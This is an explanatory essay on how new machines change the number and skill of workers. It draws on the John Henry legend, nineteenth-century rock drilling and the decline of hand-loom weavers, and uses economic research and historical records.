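# The John Henry story and skilled work: when new tools raise or reduce the number of skilled workers

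## What it means for a tool to raise or reduce the number of skilled workers

In the American ballad of John Henry, a railroad worker who hammers steel drills into rock races a steam-powered drill, beats it and dies of the effort. People use the story to argue both that machines destroy skilled work and that they create more of it, and the question is when each claim is true.

Both claims have some historical support, partly because the people who make them count different things. Economists call it automation when a machine takes over a task from people, or mechanisation when the task is physical. Someone who says that mechanisation "created jobs" in rock drilling might mean that more people now work as drillers (headcount in the occupation), or that more people work in tunnelling as a whole, including the blacksmiths who sharpen the drills and the labourers who clear the rubble (headcount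 in the industry). Neither number shows how much skill a driller's job requires, or what happened to the incumbents, the people already in the trade when the machine arrived.

In an invented example, a tunnelling industry employs 200 people, 100 of them hand drillers with years of practice. Machine drills arrive, tunnels get cheaper, and railways order more of them. Ten years later the industry employs 500 people, of whom 150 run machine drills after a month's instruction. Only 30 of those 150 are former hand drillers, and the other 70 hand drillers have left the trade. A defender of the machine could accurately say that employment has risen by 50 per cent in the occupation and 150 per cent in the industry. Someone mourning John Henry could be just as accurate in saying that the job now takes only a month to learn and that most of the original drillers have lost it.

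Whether the number of workers rises or falls can depend on whether one counts a single occupation or a wider group. Between 1980 and 2015, the number of typists fell while the number of other clerical workers grew, according to *AI and jobs*, a review of research on automation (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025). The skill a job requires and the number of people doing it can also move in opposite directions. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared 303 American occupations in 1980 and 2018. They found that automation of an occupation's more expert tasks went with lower pay and more workers, relative to other occupations, while automation of its simpler tasks went with higher pay and fewer workers.

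### Tasks, expertise and deskilling

A task is one activity, such as checking an invoice or drilling a hole, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks that the same person does. Some tasks stay bundled for practical reasons. Autor and Thompson point out that most professionals file their own travel claims because only the traveller knows why each expense arose. A worker must be able to do every task in the bundle that the machine does not do, so the hardest remaining task determines how much skill a person needs to enter the occupation.

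Expertise is the ability to do a task that most adults could not do without training. Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, illustrate it with two American occupations that prevent collisions. The median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller $137,380. Almost any adult could quickly learn to stop cars at a school crossing, so employers have a large pool to hire from. Few people can keep aircraft safely apart, and learning to do so takes long training. Expertise thus raises pay and keeps other people out of the occupation, and a machine that removes the need for it ends both effects.

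Deskilling here means a fall in the training or expertise that an occupation requires, not a person's loss of ability through lack of practice. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) emphasizes that whether automation deskills an occupation depends on which tasks the machine takes as well as how many. If the machine takes the hardest task, workers need only enough expertise for the next hardest, so more people qualify. If it takes the easy tasks, the requirement stays the same and the hard tasks fill more of the working day. Deskilling can therefore raise headcount. In the model behind *Expertise*, the people who newly qualify gain, while incumbents lose because their training no longer protects their pay.

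The best-known argument that machines deskill work in general comes from Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* appeared in the United States in 1974. *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis* summarizes his view as being that twentieth-century work generally became less skilled and workers lost control over what they did. According to *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), an essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, Braverman insisted that it was too simple to say capitalism pushes every worker steadily towards simpler tasks, though many readers have taken him to mean this. Even a general trend would not determine what happens in each trade, since one occupation can lose expertise while another gains it from the same machine.

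### How to tell whether a job is skilled

Nobody observes expertise directly, and each of the usual substitutes goes wrong in its own way.

Statistics offices rely on training to measure skill. Statistics Netherlands' *Occupational skill level* (2020), which follows the 2008 international classification of occupations, ranks occupations by the complexity and scope of their tasks, and the higher ranks require more education. This works tolerably for professions with a set course of study, but badly for crafts that people learn beside an older worker, because years of practice don't earn them a diploma. Employers can also start to demand a degree when graduates are plentiful, even though the work has not changed. And because the ranking applies to whole occupations, a machine can change people's daily work without changing their rank.

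Pay is easier to find in old records, and it responds to scarcity, which makes expertise valuable, but it also responds to other things. In Autor and Thompson's figures, averaged over 1980 and 2018, miners earned about 8 per cent more an hour than farmers, although their work scored lower on expertise. The likely explanation is that miners were paid more because their work was unpleasant and dangerous. Autor and Thompson quote Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that a blacksmith seldom earned as much as a coal miner, whose work was dirtier, more dangerous and underground. For the same reason, a rock driller's wage may not reflect the driller's skill. A strong union or a construction boom can also raise pay without any change in what the worker knows.

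A licence at least shows that the law keeps untrained people out, but that barrier depends on regulators as well as on the work. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that where an occupation needs a licence, AI can enlarge the pool of experts only indirectly, for instance by making it easier to pass the examination. If the tasks became much simpler while the licence stayed the same, a count of licence-holders would show no deskilling. The measure also can't be used for unlicensed trades, which include most of the historical ones.

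Autor and Thompson instead score each task in official American job descriptions by the rarity of its words, reasoning that specialists develop words for things that outsiders seldom discuss. The score accounts for about a third of the variation in pay between occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018, which suggests that it measures something real. But some scores are misleading. A physicist's task of devising procedures to test materials scores below average because the description uses plain words, and "mop" counts as a specialist's term because it is uncommon in print. Even after a correction for words that schoolchildren know, dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much.

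None of these measures is enough alone. For a trade like John Henry's, the best evidence, where records exist, is how long newcomers took to become competent before and after the machine arrived.

### When higher productivity adds jobs

Headcount is easier to analyze than skill, and it has a simple formula. The economist James Bessen derives it for cloth in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), but the steps are the same for any product.

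Let L be the number of workers in the industry and A their labour productivity, meaning output per worker. Total output q is then

q = A · L.

Suppose that firms compete and that wages are their only cost. A worker who earns w and makes A units adds w/A to the cost of each one, and competition pushes the price p down to that cost:

p = w / A.

At this price customers buy a quantity D(p). Firms produce what customers buy, so D(p) = A · L, and dividing both sides by A gives employment:

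L = D(p) / A.

A better tool raises A, so a given output needs fewer workers. But it also lowers the price, which increases purchases. Whether employment rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Demand is elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

Write ε for the elasticity. If productivity rises by one per cent, the price falls by about one per cent and purchases rise by about ε per cent, while the labour in each unit falls by about one per cent. Employment therefore changes by about (ε − 1) per cent. In the notation of calculus,

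d ln L / d ln A = ε − 1.

A one per cent gain in productivity raises employment by one per cent if the elasticity is 2, but lowers it by half a per cent if the elasticity is 0.5.

Larger gains compound. If the elasticity stays constant, a doubling of productivity halves the price and multiplies purchases by 2 to the power ε. Each unit now needs half the labour, so employment ends at 2 to the power (ε − 1) times its old level. Here is the result for an industry that begins with 100 workers who make 10 units each:

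| Elasticity of demand | Units sold after productivity doubles | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 |

The machine is equally good in every row. People who expect job losses often have in mind the first row, where fewer workers do the same amount of work. The speed of improvement does not determine whether jobs are lost either. Bessen notes that where demand is elastic, faster technical change means faster job growth.

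Assuming a constant elasticity of demand is convenient, but it is a poor assumption over a long period. Bessen takes the reason from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about the price of stone in 1844. When stone is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most. As it gets cheaper, they use it in place of brick, and then to pave roads. A price cut raises demand a lot when stone is still too expensive for many uses, and only a little when customers already have nearly all the stone they want.

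In one of Bessen's examples, the values that customers place on different uses follow an exponential distribution, so the elasticity of demand is proportional to the price. If an industry starts at an elasticity of 4, two doublings of productivity, each of which halves the price, bring the elasticity down to 1, and employment peaks at about five times its original level. Every further improvement reduces employment, and by the sixth doubling the industry employs fewer people than it did at the start. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) argues that this rise and fall, the inverted U, describes the American cotton, steel and car industries. A count taken a decade after a machine arrives may therefore show the opposite effect from a count taken after a century.

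### Where the formula stops

The formula applies only if producing each unit still takes some human work. If a machine does all the work, higher sales create no jobs in that work, however elastic the demand. Bessen sets this case aside as historically rare, since only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. This is only partly reassuring, because an occupation that had lost nine-tenths of its workers would still count as surviving.

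Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, object to treating all technology as a rise in output per worker. In their example, a better drill makes workers more productive at drilling but leaves the task with them, whereas automation takes the task away. A steam drill falls between the two, because it does the striking but people still have to place and tend it. The distinction matters most for pay, because automation can lower the real wages of the workers it displaces even as output grows. A tool that helps workers drill faster can also reduce what they earn if demand for drilling is inelastic.

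The savings must also reach the price. In Bessen's version they do so in full, because wages are the only cost. Suppose instead that wages make up half the cost of a unit and machinery and materials the other half, and that productivity doubles while those other costs per unit stay the same. The price then falls by a quarter instead of a half. At an elasticity of 2, purchases rise by 78 per cent, but each unit needs half the labour, so employment drops to 89 per cent of its old level, whereas the same elasticity doubled employment in the table. For small changes, employment rises only if the elasticity exceeds 1 divided by labour's share of the cost, which is 2 here. The effect is also weaker when a firm without competitors keeps part of the saving as profit, or when the task is a small part of what the customer buys. If the labour of drilling makes up a tenth of the cost of a railway, halving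 it lowers the price of the railway by only five per cent, so demand for railways rises less.

Finally, the formula assumes that wages are fixed, because the industry is a small part of the economy and can hire as many people as it wants at the going rate. This is doubtful for skilled work, at least for some years. When a trade takes five years to learn and demand jumps, employers bid up the pay of the people who already know it, so the product's price falls less and headcount grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The shortage also gives employers a reason to look for a machine that newcomers can run.

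Even where all these conditions hold, L includes unskilled workers as well as skilled ones, so elastic demand can enlarge an industry while reducing the number of skilled workers like John Henry. If 80 of an industry's 100 workers are skilled, and a machine doubles employment to 200 but only 30 per cent of those jobs need the old level of skill, the number of skilled workers falls from 80 to 60.

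L also does not show whether the skilled workers counted after a change are the same people counted before it. An occupation can double in size over twenty years while most of the people who were in it at the start leave and never return. Bessen expects that automation may force workers into new industries that call for different skills, even if it causes no mass unemployment. Most task models leave out this transition, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, because they compare the economy before the machine with the economy after it has adjusted. During the transition, displaced workers search for jobs, find that their skills do not fit the vacancies, and may spend long periods without work.

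## John Henry and the mechanisation of rock drilling

In the ballad, John Henry drives steel fourteen feet into the rock while the steam drill makes only nine. The song does not cover the later improvement of the machines. Tunnel and mine records from the period help explain what happened to the other drillers, but they are less useful for establishing whether the race took place.

### The search for the race

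The scholars Guy Johnson and Louis Chappell began looking for the real John Henry in the 1920s, when some of the men who built the railways of the 1870s were still alive. They asked about the Big Bend Tunnel in West Virginia, which the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway built between 1870 and 1872 and which some versions of the ballad name. In 1927 Johnson found one man, Neal Miller, who said he had carried water and drills there at 17 and had watched the race. Others had only heard about it. Pete Sanders, whom Chappell interviewed in 1925, had worked at the tunnel but heard the story from two other men, according to West Virginia Archives and History. The railway's chief engineer told Johnson that the builders of Big Bend never used steam drills and that fire had destroyed the papers. Johnson thought one could argue the case either way. Brett Williams, writing in the West Virginia Encyclopedia,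 accepts that a man like John Henry did beat the machine, but grants that scholars cannot recover the details of his life.

The historian Scott Reynolds Nelson placed the race at the Lewis Tunnel in Virginia, about 40 miles from Big Bend. In *Steel Drivin' Man* (2006), he identified John Henry as John William Henry, a convict whom the Virginia Penitentiary leased out to work on the same railway. Nelson also found the railway's tunnelling records, which contain no trace of a steam drill at Big Bend but good evidence of steam drills at Lewis, where convicts worked beside them. The prison's entries for Henry stop in 1873. In some versions of the ballad, people take John Henry's body to "the white house" and bury it in sand near a railway. Nelson matches the white house to a white building at the penitentiary.

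The retired chemist John Garst, in *On the Trail of the Real John Henry*, replies that nobody has shown that this convict drove steel or that anyone raced a machine at the Lewis Tunnel, and that no witness or version of the ballad mentions the tunnel. Garst thinks Alabama is a more likely site. His candidate is John Henry Dabney, a former slave from Mississippi who followed a railway engineer, the son of his former owner, to the tunnels through Oak and Coosa Mountains in 1887. C. C. Spencer claimed to have seen the race there, and several informants agreed on the name Dabney and the two mountains. Nelson answers that Garst has no evidence of a steam drill there, and that the supporting census entry lists only a Henry Dabney working on a farm.

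One of Garst's arguments shows how weak such evidence can be. An informant dated John Henry's death to 20 September 1882. Garst changed the year to 1887, the only year when builders were at work on the line in September, and noticed that the date then fell on a Tuesday, the day given in one version of the ballad. A random date has one chance in seven of falling on a Tuesday, so Garst put the probability that the story was true at 86 per cent. He later withdrew the calculation, rightly, because it confused the chance that a false date would match the ballad with the chance that a matching date is false.

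No site has both a documented steam drill and a witness to the race. Lewis has better documents, while Big Bend has far more testimony. Singers may have attached an event from one tunnel to another, or several contests may have become one.

### Hammer, steel and shaker

Workers got through hard rock by drilling narrow holes, packing them with explosive and blasting. According to *The Rock Drill And Civilization*, Larry Hoffman's history of the drill in Invention & Technology, a crew might need to drill 30 holes, totalling 120 feet, to extend a passage four feet wide and six feet high by another four feet. The crew could blunt 200 steel rods over several days of this work. Boys carried the blunt rods to the blacksmith and brought sharp ones back.

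John Henry's trade needed two people. The hammerman struck the end of a steel drill with a hammer of about nine pounds. The shaker held the steel and turned it between blows so that its edge struck fresh rock. Gillette (1904), in *Rock Excavation Methods and Cost*, advises an eighth of a turn each time, and adds that most hand-drilled holes came out three-cornered anyway. The shaker also kept the hole clear, because powdered rock cushions the blow and can grip the steel. In Sanders's account, John Henry told his shaker to give it "two quick shakes and a twist" to make the dust fly out. If the shaker held the steel a little out of line, the next swing could break a hand. When the hammerman tired, the two could change places without interrupting the rhythm.

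Drilling speed depended on the rock and the angle. Gillette timed teams of three drilling straight down, with one holding the drill and two striking it. In ten hours they drilled 7 feet of granite, 11 of basalt or 16 of limestone. Drilling horizontally, as tunnel work often requires, was about half as fast in an experiment Gillette reports. In the tough rock of the Hoosac Tunnel in Massachusetts, each driller averaged only three and a half feet a shift in 1865. The ballad doesn't state how long the race lasted, but fourteen feet would have been a respectable day's work in soft rock and a remarkable one in granite.

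It is not entirely clear how long these skills took to learn. Gillette thought almost any beginner could drill holes a few inches deep with a hammer, but deeper holes required more accuracy and endurance. Pay suggests that drilling was modestly skilled work. At the Nesquehoning Tunnel in Pennsylvania in 1870, drillers earned $2.25 for an eight-hour shift, an eighth more than the $2 paid to labourers, and part of the difference may have been compensation for danger.

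### From steam to compressed air

The first machine drills ran on steam, which worked poorly in tunnels. Steam loses heat and pressure in a pipe, so the boiler had to stand close to the drill, and early hoses could not carry steam to a moving machine. The steam also filled the tunnel with heat and vapour. In the 1860s, engineers on the Mont Cenis Tunnel, between France and Italy, showed that compressed air could travel much further. The compressors wasted most of the energy they used, but the drills' exhaust was cool, breathable air.

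The drill also had to be durable. Massachusetts had taken over the Hoosac Tunnel, a railway tunnel nearly five miles long, and in June 1866 it replaced hand drilling at the eastern face with air-powered drills. These machines hit the rock about 200 times a minute and quickly shook themselves apart. *Report on the Hoosac Tunnel and Troy and Greenfield Railroad*, by the legislature's Joint Standing Committee of 1866, records 1,084 breakdowns between July and November. The longest run without a failure was five days. Hoffman estimates that it took forty drills to keep five or six working.

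The crews at the eastern face had advanced about 56 feet a month by hand. With the machines, they advanced 26.5 feet in July and 54.5 in September, before working drills ran short. Men still drilling by hand at the west shaft averaged about 60 feet a month from June to November. These distances favour hand drilling, John Henry's method, but they slightly overstate how well it did against the machines, because the machine crews were cutting a taller and slightly wider passage. By the committee's dimensions, the machine crews removed about a tenth more rock a month than the hand drillers had, even with the breakdowns.

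Charles Burleigh, a machinist who had worked on the failed drill, had a stronger one in the tunnel by November 1866. It typically ran for about five days between repairs, and mechanics could usually fix it on the spot. Brierley (1976), in *Construction of the Hoosac Tunnel 1855 to 1876*, reports that the eastern face advanced 1,187 feet in 1867, compared with 570 the year before, even though the passage was wider by then. Hoffman credits nitroglycerine, a far stronger explosive than gunpowder, with much of the gain. But by Brierley's account, the tunnel's nitroglycerine factory didn't start production until January 1868, so the drill probably accounts for most of the gain in 1867.

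At Hoffman's average of two feet an hour for a two-man team, the fourteen feet in the ballad would take seven hours. Burleigh drills clearing the Hell Gate reef in New York Harbor in the 1870s averaged 30 feet in an eight-hour shift, or about 26 feet in seven hours. A steam drill that made only nine feet in that time must have spent much of the race stopped or stuck, which was normal enough for the machines of 1866. This is harder to believe for 1887, when many mines had relied on machine drills for years, although a salesman could still have brought a bad one to Alabama.

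### What machine drilling cost

Faster drills did not always make drilling cheaper. The table shows the change in cost from hand to machine drilling at five sites. The Mont Cenis figure is from Hoffman and the Nesquehoning figure is from Gillette. The other three are from *Trials on technology suggest significant cost-saving* (Jaehnig, 2022), which draws on reports of the time.

| Site | Change in cost | Detail |
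|---|---|---|
| Mont Cenis Tunnel, from 1861 | up 150 per cent | three times as fast as hand drilling |
| Nesquehoning Tunnel, 1870 | down 75 per cent | 56 cents a foot to 14, leaving out interest and depreciation |
| Hell Gate, 1870s | down about 62 per cent | 95 cents a foot to 36 or 37, including repairs |
| Atlantic copper mine, Michigan, about 1880 | down 41 per cent | $17 to $10, by the mine agent's account |
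| Osceola copper mine, Michigan, 1880 | down 40 or 20 per cent | 40 in cutting out ore, 20 in driving passages |

Railway companies would pay for speed because a tunnel earned nothing until it was finished. Mine owners cared more about cost, and Hoffman observes that the drill saved little money where labour was cheap. In the copper mines of Michigan's Lake Superior district, the early Burleigh drill was also too big for passages four feet wide and six feet high. The smaller Rand drill fitted, and 15 of the district's 20 working mines adopted it between 1879 and 1883, according to the Daily Mining Gazette (2022).

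One analysis that Hoffman cites estimated that drilling blast holes made up two-thirds of the total cost of mining. On that figure, a 40 per cent saving on drilling would lower the total cost by about 27 per cent, which is large enough for the response of demand to matter.

### What happened to the drillers

Nobody seems to have counted skilled drillers as a separate group before and after the machines came. The figures cover a gang at one tunnel face, the miners of one company or the whole payroll of a mine, and they do not all change in the same direction.

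Machine drilling sped up the work at the Hoosac Tunnel without shrinking the crew at the face. A hand-drilling shift had eleven men: five holders, five strikers and a foreman. The Joint Standing Committee of 1866 put a full crew at thirteen for the first machines and probably fifteen for Burleigh's. Because a tunnel has a fixed length, a crew of similar size that advances twice as fast is out of work in half the time. Drillers as a group kept their employment only if railways ordered enough new tunnels to make up for the lost work.

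The clearest evidence of job losses comes from the copper mines. According to research by the historian Larry Lankton, reported in *The evolution of technology redefined mining methods* (Jaehnig, 2023), the district's Calumet and Hecla company was producing more by 1882 with 20 per cent fewer miners. Output per miner had therefore risen by more than a quarter. The drill accounts for only part of this rise, because the company introduced stronger explosives at about the same time.

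Employment at one company can differ from the trend across a district, however. *Advances in technology saved many mines* (Daily Mining Gazette, 2022) reports that the Rand drill let owners reopen abandoned mines where hand drilling had been unprofitable, and keep declining ones open. This differs from Bessen's formula, in which productivity creates jobs by lowering the price. A small copper mine has little influence on the price of copper, so lower costs can allow it to reopen even if the price doesn't change. The reopened mines must have hired some drillers, but it is uncertain whether they hired as many as the large mines shed.

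Jaehnig writes that by 1885 the miners' old skills and experience "meant very little anymore". That is fair for the hammerman's swing and the shaker's timing, which the machine took over almost completely, but less so for the rest of the job. Somebody still had to anchor a drill weighing hundreds of pounds so that the recoil didn't bring it down on the crew, and miners now had to handle more dangerous explosives.

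The Hoosac figures give a rough idea of how long the new work took to learn. The committee attributed the recovery from 26.5 feet in July to 54.5 feet in September to the men's growing familiarity with the machines. So a crew could become fairly good in about three months, although these men already knew tunnels and the breakdowns make the estimate less certain. At the Osceola mine, two men and a boy worked each drill per shift, and we can guess that the boy's work took less training than holding steel for a hammerman.

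Much of the foreman's judgement passed to whoever designed the drilling pattern. When men drilled by hand at the Hoosac, the foreman looked at the rock and chose where to drill each hole. The later machine crews drilled a standard pattern, with a wedge of holes in the centre that they blasted first and further sets around it.

The machines also created skilled jobs away from the rock face. The committee's list of 165 people at the eastern end of the tunnel in July 1866 includes six drill runners, four mechanics in iron, and six men for the engine and compressors. There was a machine shop with lathes and a planer, and a factory in Fitchburg supplied new parts. Hand drilling had needed none of these workers. It had always needed blacksmiths, and the eastern end still had eight of them and their helpers. The new specialists were few compared with the 121 manual labourers listed, and a hammerman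 had no obvious way to become a machinist.

Evidence on pay is the weakest. The wages quoted above are for hand drillers, and without matching figures for machine drillers in the same place, nobody can say whether drillers continued to earn slightly more than labourers. Evidence on what happened to individual drillers is similarly weak. Jaehnig follows one of them, Timothy O'Shea, an Irish immigrant who worked at the Hoosac Tunnel in 1856 and later at Calumet and Hecla, where, in Jaehnig's view, he was undoubtedly running a Rand drill by about 1880. If so, he was an existing driller who kept his place by learning the machine, but there is no such account of the miners who made up the missing 20 per cent.

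The labour needed for each foot of tunnel eventually fell enormously. Crews driving the Carlton Tunnel in Colorado between 1939 and 1941 advanced 1,879 feet in their best month. Hoffman notes that this was further than crews at the Hoosac advanced in their best year, and that it took less than a third of the manpower. The Carlton crews also had trucks, telephones and mechanical loaders, so drills explain only part of the gain. Still, after a change of that size, the number of drillers would have fallen unless tunnelling and mining grew hugely.

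### The one-man drill

The miners of the Lake Superior district faced the question again thirty years later, and this time they fought over it. By 1912 two men ran each drill. That year the managers announced that they would switch entirely to lighter drills that one man could handle. The Daily Mining Gazette's *Miners, managers and one-man drills* (2016) reports that union organisers from the Western Federation of Miners warned that the new drill would put half the miners out of work. The historian Gary Kaunonen says in the Daily Press' *Copper miners lives 100 years ago results in bitter labor strike* (2013) that almost half the skilled miners would have lost their jobs.

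With one man on each drill instead of two, the mines could have kept every driller only by running twice as many drills, which would have meant hoisting and selling roughly twice as much rock.

Miners objected to working alone as well as to losing jobs. Under the old system each man had a partner who could fetch help if the roof came down or the lights went out, as Michigan Tech's *The One-Man Drill* explains, and who kept him company through a shift of ten hours or more. The danger of working alone was real, since two years before the strike the mines averaged more than one fatal accident a week, according to the Michigan Tech Archives' *Strike, Miners*. About 15,000 miners stopped work on 23 July 1913. They demanded an eight-hour day, higher wages, recognition of the union and the abolition of the one-man drill, according to the Samuel Gompers Papers. The union's ballot before the strike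 had not mentioned the drill. The employers refused to negotiate.

Cost sheets from the Quincy mine allow a partial check on the union's forecast. The mine had almost 500 fewer workers in July 1915 than in July 1910, according to Michigan Tech's *Labor Forces*. Michigan Tech's *Mining Costs* reports that it hoisted about 100,000 tons of rock in each of those months, from four shafts in 1910 and three in 1915. So output had not grown to create work for the men the drill replaced. But the job losses can't all be attributed to the drill, because the sheets cover everyone on the payroll, some miners may have left the district because of the strike, and closing a shaft saves labour whatever drill a mine uses.

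Faster drilling also left other tasks as slow as before. Trammers, many of them immigrants from eastern Europe, loaded the broken rock into cars and pushed the cars to the shaft by hand. Calumet and Hecla kept using them for more than a decade after 1900, according to Michigan Tech. Tramming could therefore become a bottleneck task, one that people still do and that limits total output however fast the other tasks become. A mine would then need more trammers per driller, which would shift its workforce towards heavy labour even if the remaining drillers were as skilled as before.

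### Dust and convict labour

Drilling also harmed workers' lungs, which a count of drillers does not show. It produces fine silica dust, and miners who breathed it for years developed silicosis, a lung disease that gradually makes breathing harder. Hand drillers already suffered from it, especially when they drilled upwards, because the water that would have held the dust down ran out of the hole. Nelson believes silicosis, not exhaustion, killed John Henry. The Library of Virginia considers it almost certain that the steam drills at the Lewis Tunnel added to the workers' illness.

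Later machines made the dust worse. In the 1890s manufacturers introduced light drills that struck about 1,400 blows a minute, and miners came to call them widow makers. The Colorado inventor J. George Leyner then built a more powerful drill that used a jet of air to blow the dust out of the hole and into the passage where the men stood. Miners refused to use it. Leyner recalled all of the roughly 75 drills he had sold and refitted them to send water through the drill steel, which kept the dust down without giving up the saving in labour. At Lake Superior, miners objected to the saving in labour itself, and the owners did not give way.

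Forced labour complicates the comparison further. Hundreds of prisoners from the Richmond penitentiary, leased by the state to contractors, built the Lewis Tunnel. Nelson explains in his reply to Garst that the contracts required the contractor to return every prisoner, dead or alive, or pay a hundred-dollar fine. The prison surgeon attributed many of the convicts' deaths to work on the tunnel. If John Henry was one of these men, he had not chosen the trade and could not leave it, and he probably learned it in a few years at most.

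None of the usual measures of skilled work applies well to convict drillers. A headcount would list each one as a job, but he had no market wage to indicate his skill. A machine that took over his drilling would not have taken away his livelihood, and the contractor could have made him shovel rock in the same dust. Leasing can also delay the machine's arrival, because a contractor with cheap prisoners has less to gain from buying drills. A machine can therefore spread slowly because employers were able to treat workers badly, as well as because the workers were good at the job.

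## Power looms and the two kinds of weaver

We have better records of weavers than of rock drillers. British parliamentary committees repeatedly investigated weavers' poverty, and some American mills recorded each weaver's monthly output. These records cover both people who wove by hand, mostly at home, and people who tended power looms in factories. Hand weaving collapsed as power-loom weaving grew, and few people seem to have moved from one to the other.

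### What the power loom took over

Cloth consists of two sets of threads that cross at right angles. The warp threads run lengthwise, stretched between two beams, and a coarse cotton cloth a yard wide has about 1,800 of them. A hand-loom weaver raised some of these threads to open a gap, passed a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread, or weft, through it, and pushed the new thread tight against the finished cloth. Then the weaver raised a different set of threads and sent the shuttle back. Between these movements the weaver let out more warp, wound up the cloth, mended broken threads and put full bobbins in the shuttle. Before weaving began, someone had to prepare the warp and stiffen it with starch.

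*More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) follows these tasks through nineteenth-century American mills. The first power looms raised the threads, drove the shuttle, packed the weft, let out the warp and wound up the cloth. Other workers in the mill prepared the warp. The weaver still replaced empty shuttles, mended threads and noticed faults before they ruined the cloth, because these jobs were too difficult to mechanise.

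Later devices took over some of those jobs too. Early looms already had a rod that stopped the machine if the shuttle got stuck, which could otherwise break hundreds of threads. From 1825 a self-adjusting clamp kept the edges of the cloth from pulling in. By Bessen's figures, resetting the old clamp on an early power loom had taken about half a minute in every four. The weft fork, which stopped the loom when the crosswise thread broke or ran out, dates from the 1830s, but few American mills used it before the 1870s. Weavers went on replacing empty bobbins by hand until the Northrup loom, which mills first used in 1895.

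Weavers could look after more looms when each one needed less work. The table gives Bessen's figures for plain, coarse cotton cloth. The hand-loom row is an estimate, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Year and place | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom per hour | Yards per weaver per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810, hand loom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1819, Waltham, Massachusetts | 1.84 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
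| 1835, a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts | 1.84 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 1855, the same mill | 3.43 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| 1879, five steam-powered mills | 6.0 | 4.13 | 24.8 |
| 1901, three mills | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 |

Output per weaver rose about 25-fold, more because each weaver ran seven looms than because each loom ran faster. Tetsuji Okazaki describes a similar change in Japanese silk weavers' work in the early twentieth century. Power looms took over their routine tasks, and the weavers concentrated on other tasks, such as stopping the loom and supplying new thread.

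### The hand-loom weavers

Spinning machines at first made hand-loom weavers prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s but only 300 by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Weaving became the bottleneck, and by some accounts weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. The trade was easy to learn, cost little to start and could be done at home, so thousands of people took it up, including spinners whom the machines had displaced.

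Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce estimates of British cotton employment that George Wood published in 1910. The last column includes spinners, and Wood gives no separate figures for factory weavers after 1833.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Factory weavers | All cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 |
| 1801 | 164,000 | – | 83,000 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 107,000 |
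| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | 452,000 |

Weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. In 1806 the average hand-loom weaver earned 240 pence (20 shillings) a week, about twice as much as a cotton factory worker. That fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 by 1830. Using a price index by the economic historian Robert Allen, Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820. By 1820 they were about a quarter of their level in the best years. Near Colne, in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. After rent and loom upkeep, that left less than 8 shillings for food, clothing and everything else.

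These figures may be imprecise or exaggerated, because piecework earnings varied a great deal and weavers who petitioned Parliament had a reason to exaggerate. But witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline. The weekly figures may even understate the decline, because weavers in the 1830s seem to have worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse mainly to the power loom. Their explanation is convincing for the years after 1820 but less so for the years before. By 1820 weekly pay had fallen by 59 per cent, yet Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and still had 240,000 hand-loom weavers. At Bolton, the rate for weaving muslin began to fall after 1800, when hand looms still made almost all British cotton cloth. Between 1806 and 1820 the trade gained 56,000 hand-loom weavers and about 11,000 factory weavers. Overcrowding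 therefore probably caused much of the early fall in pay, and the power loom then made recovery impossible. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms. The historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, estimates that in the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a hand weaver.

The early high pay is also weak evidence of expertise. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one place but elsewhere write that the trade generally did not need much skill. Each description may fit a different group of weavers. For those who made plain cloth, high pay seems to have come from a shortage of weavers, which ended as newcomers arrived.

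### Why the growth of the mills did not help them

After riots against spinning machines in 1779, resistance faded because displaced spinners could take up weaving, a growing trade that they could also do at home. The hand-loom weavers had no such trade to turn to. Machines already did the spinning, and coal miners, for example, earned about the same in 1822 as in 1800. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He retracted this in a new chapter published two years later, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him.

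The mills eventually hired on a large scale, but most of the jobs went to people who had not been hand-loom weavers. Between 1820 and 1833 the mills added 64,000 weaving jobs, while the number of hand-loom weavers fell by only 27,000. Even if all 27,000 had moved to the mills, they would have filled less than half of the new jobs. Mill owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control than experienced men.

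Later the problem was a shortage of jobs. From 1833 to 1850 the hand-loom trade lost 173,000 people, while the cotton factories, including the spinning mills, added 123,000. Employment in the whole industry fell from 427,000 in 1831 to 371,000 in 1850, then rose to 455,000 by 1862, when a weaver who had been 30 in 1831 would have been 61.

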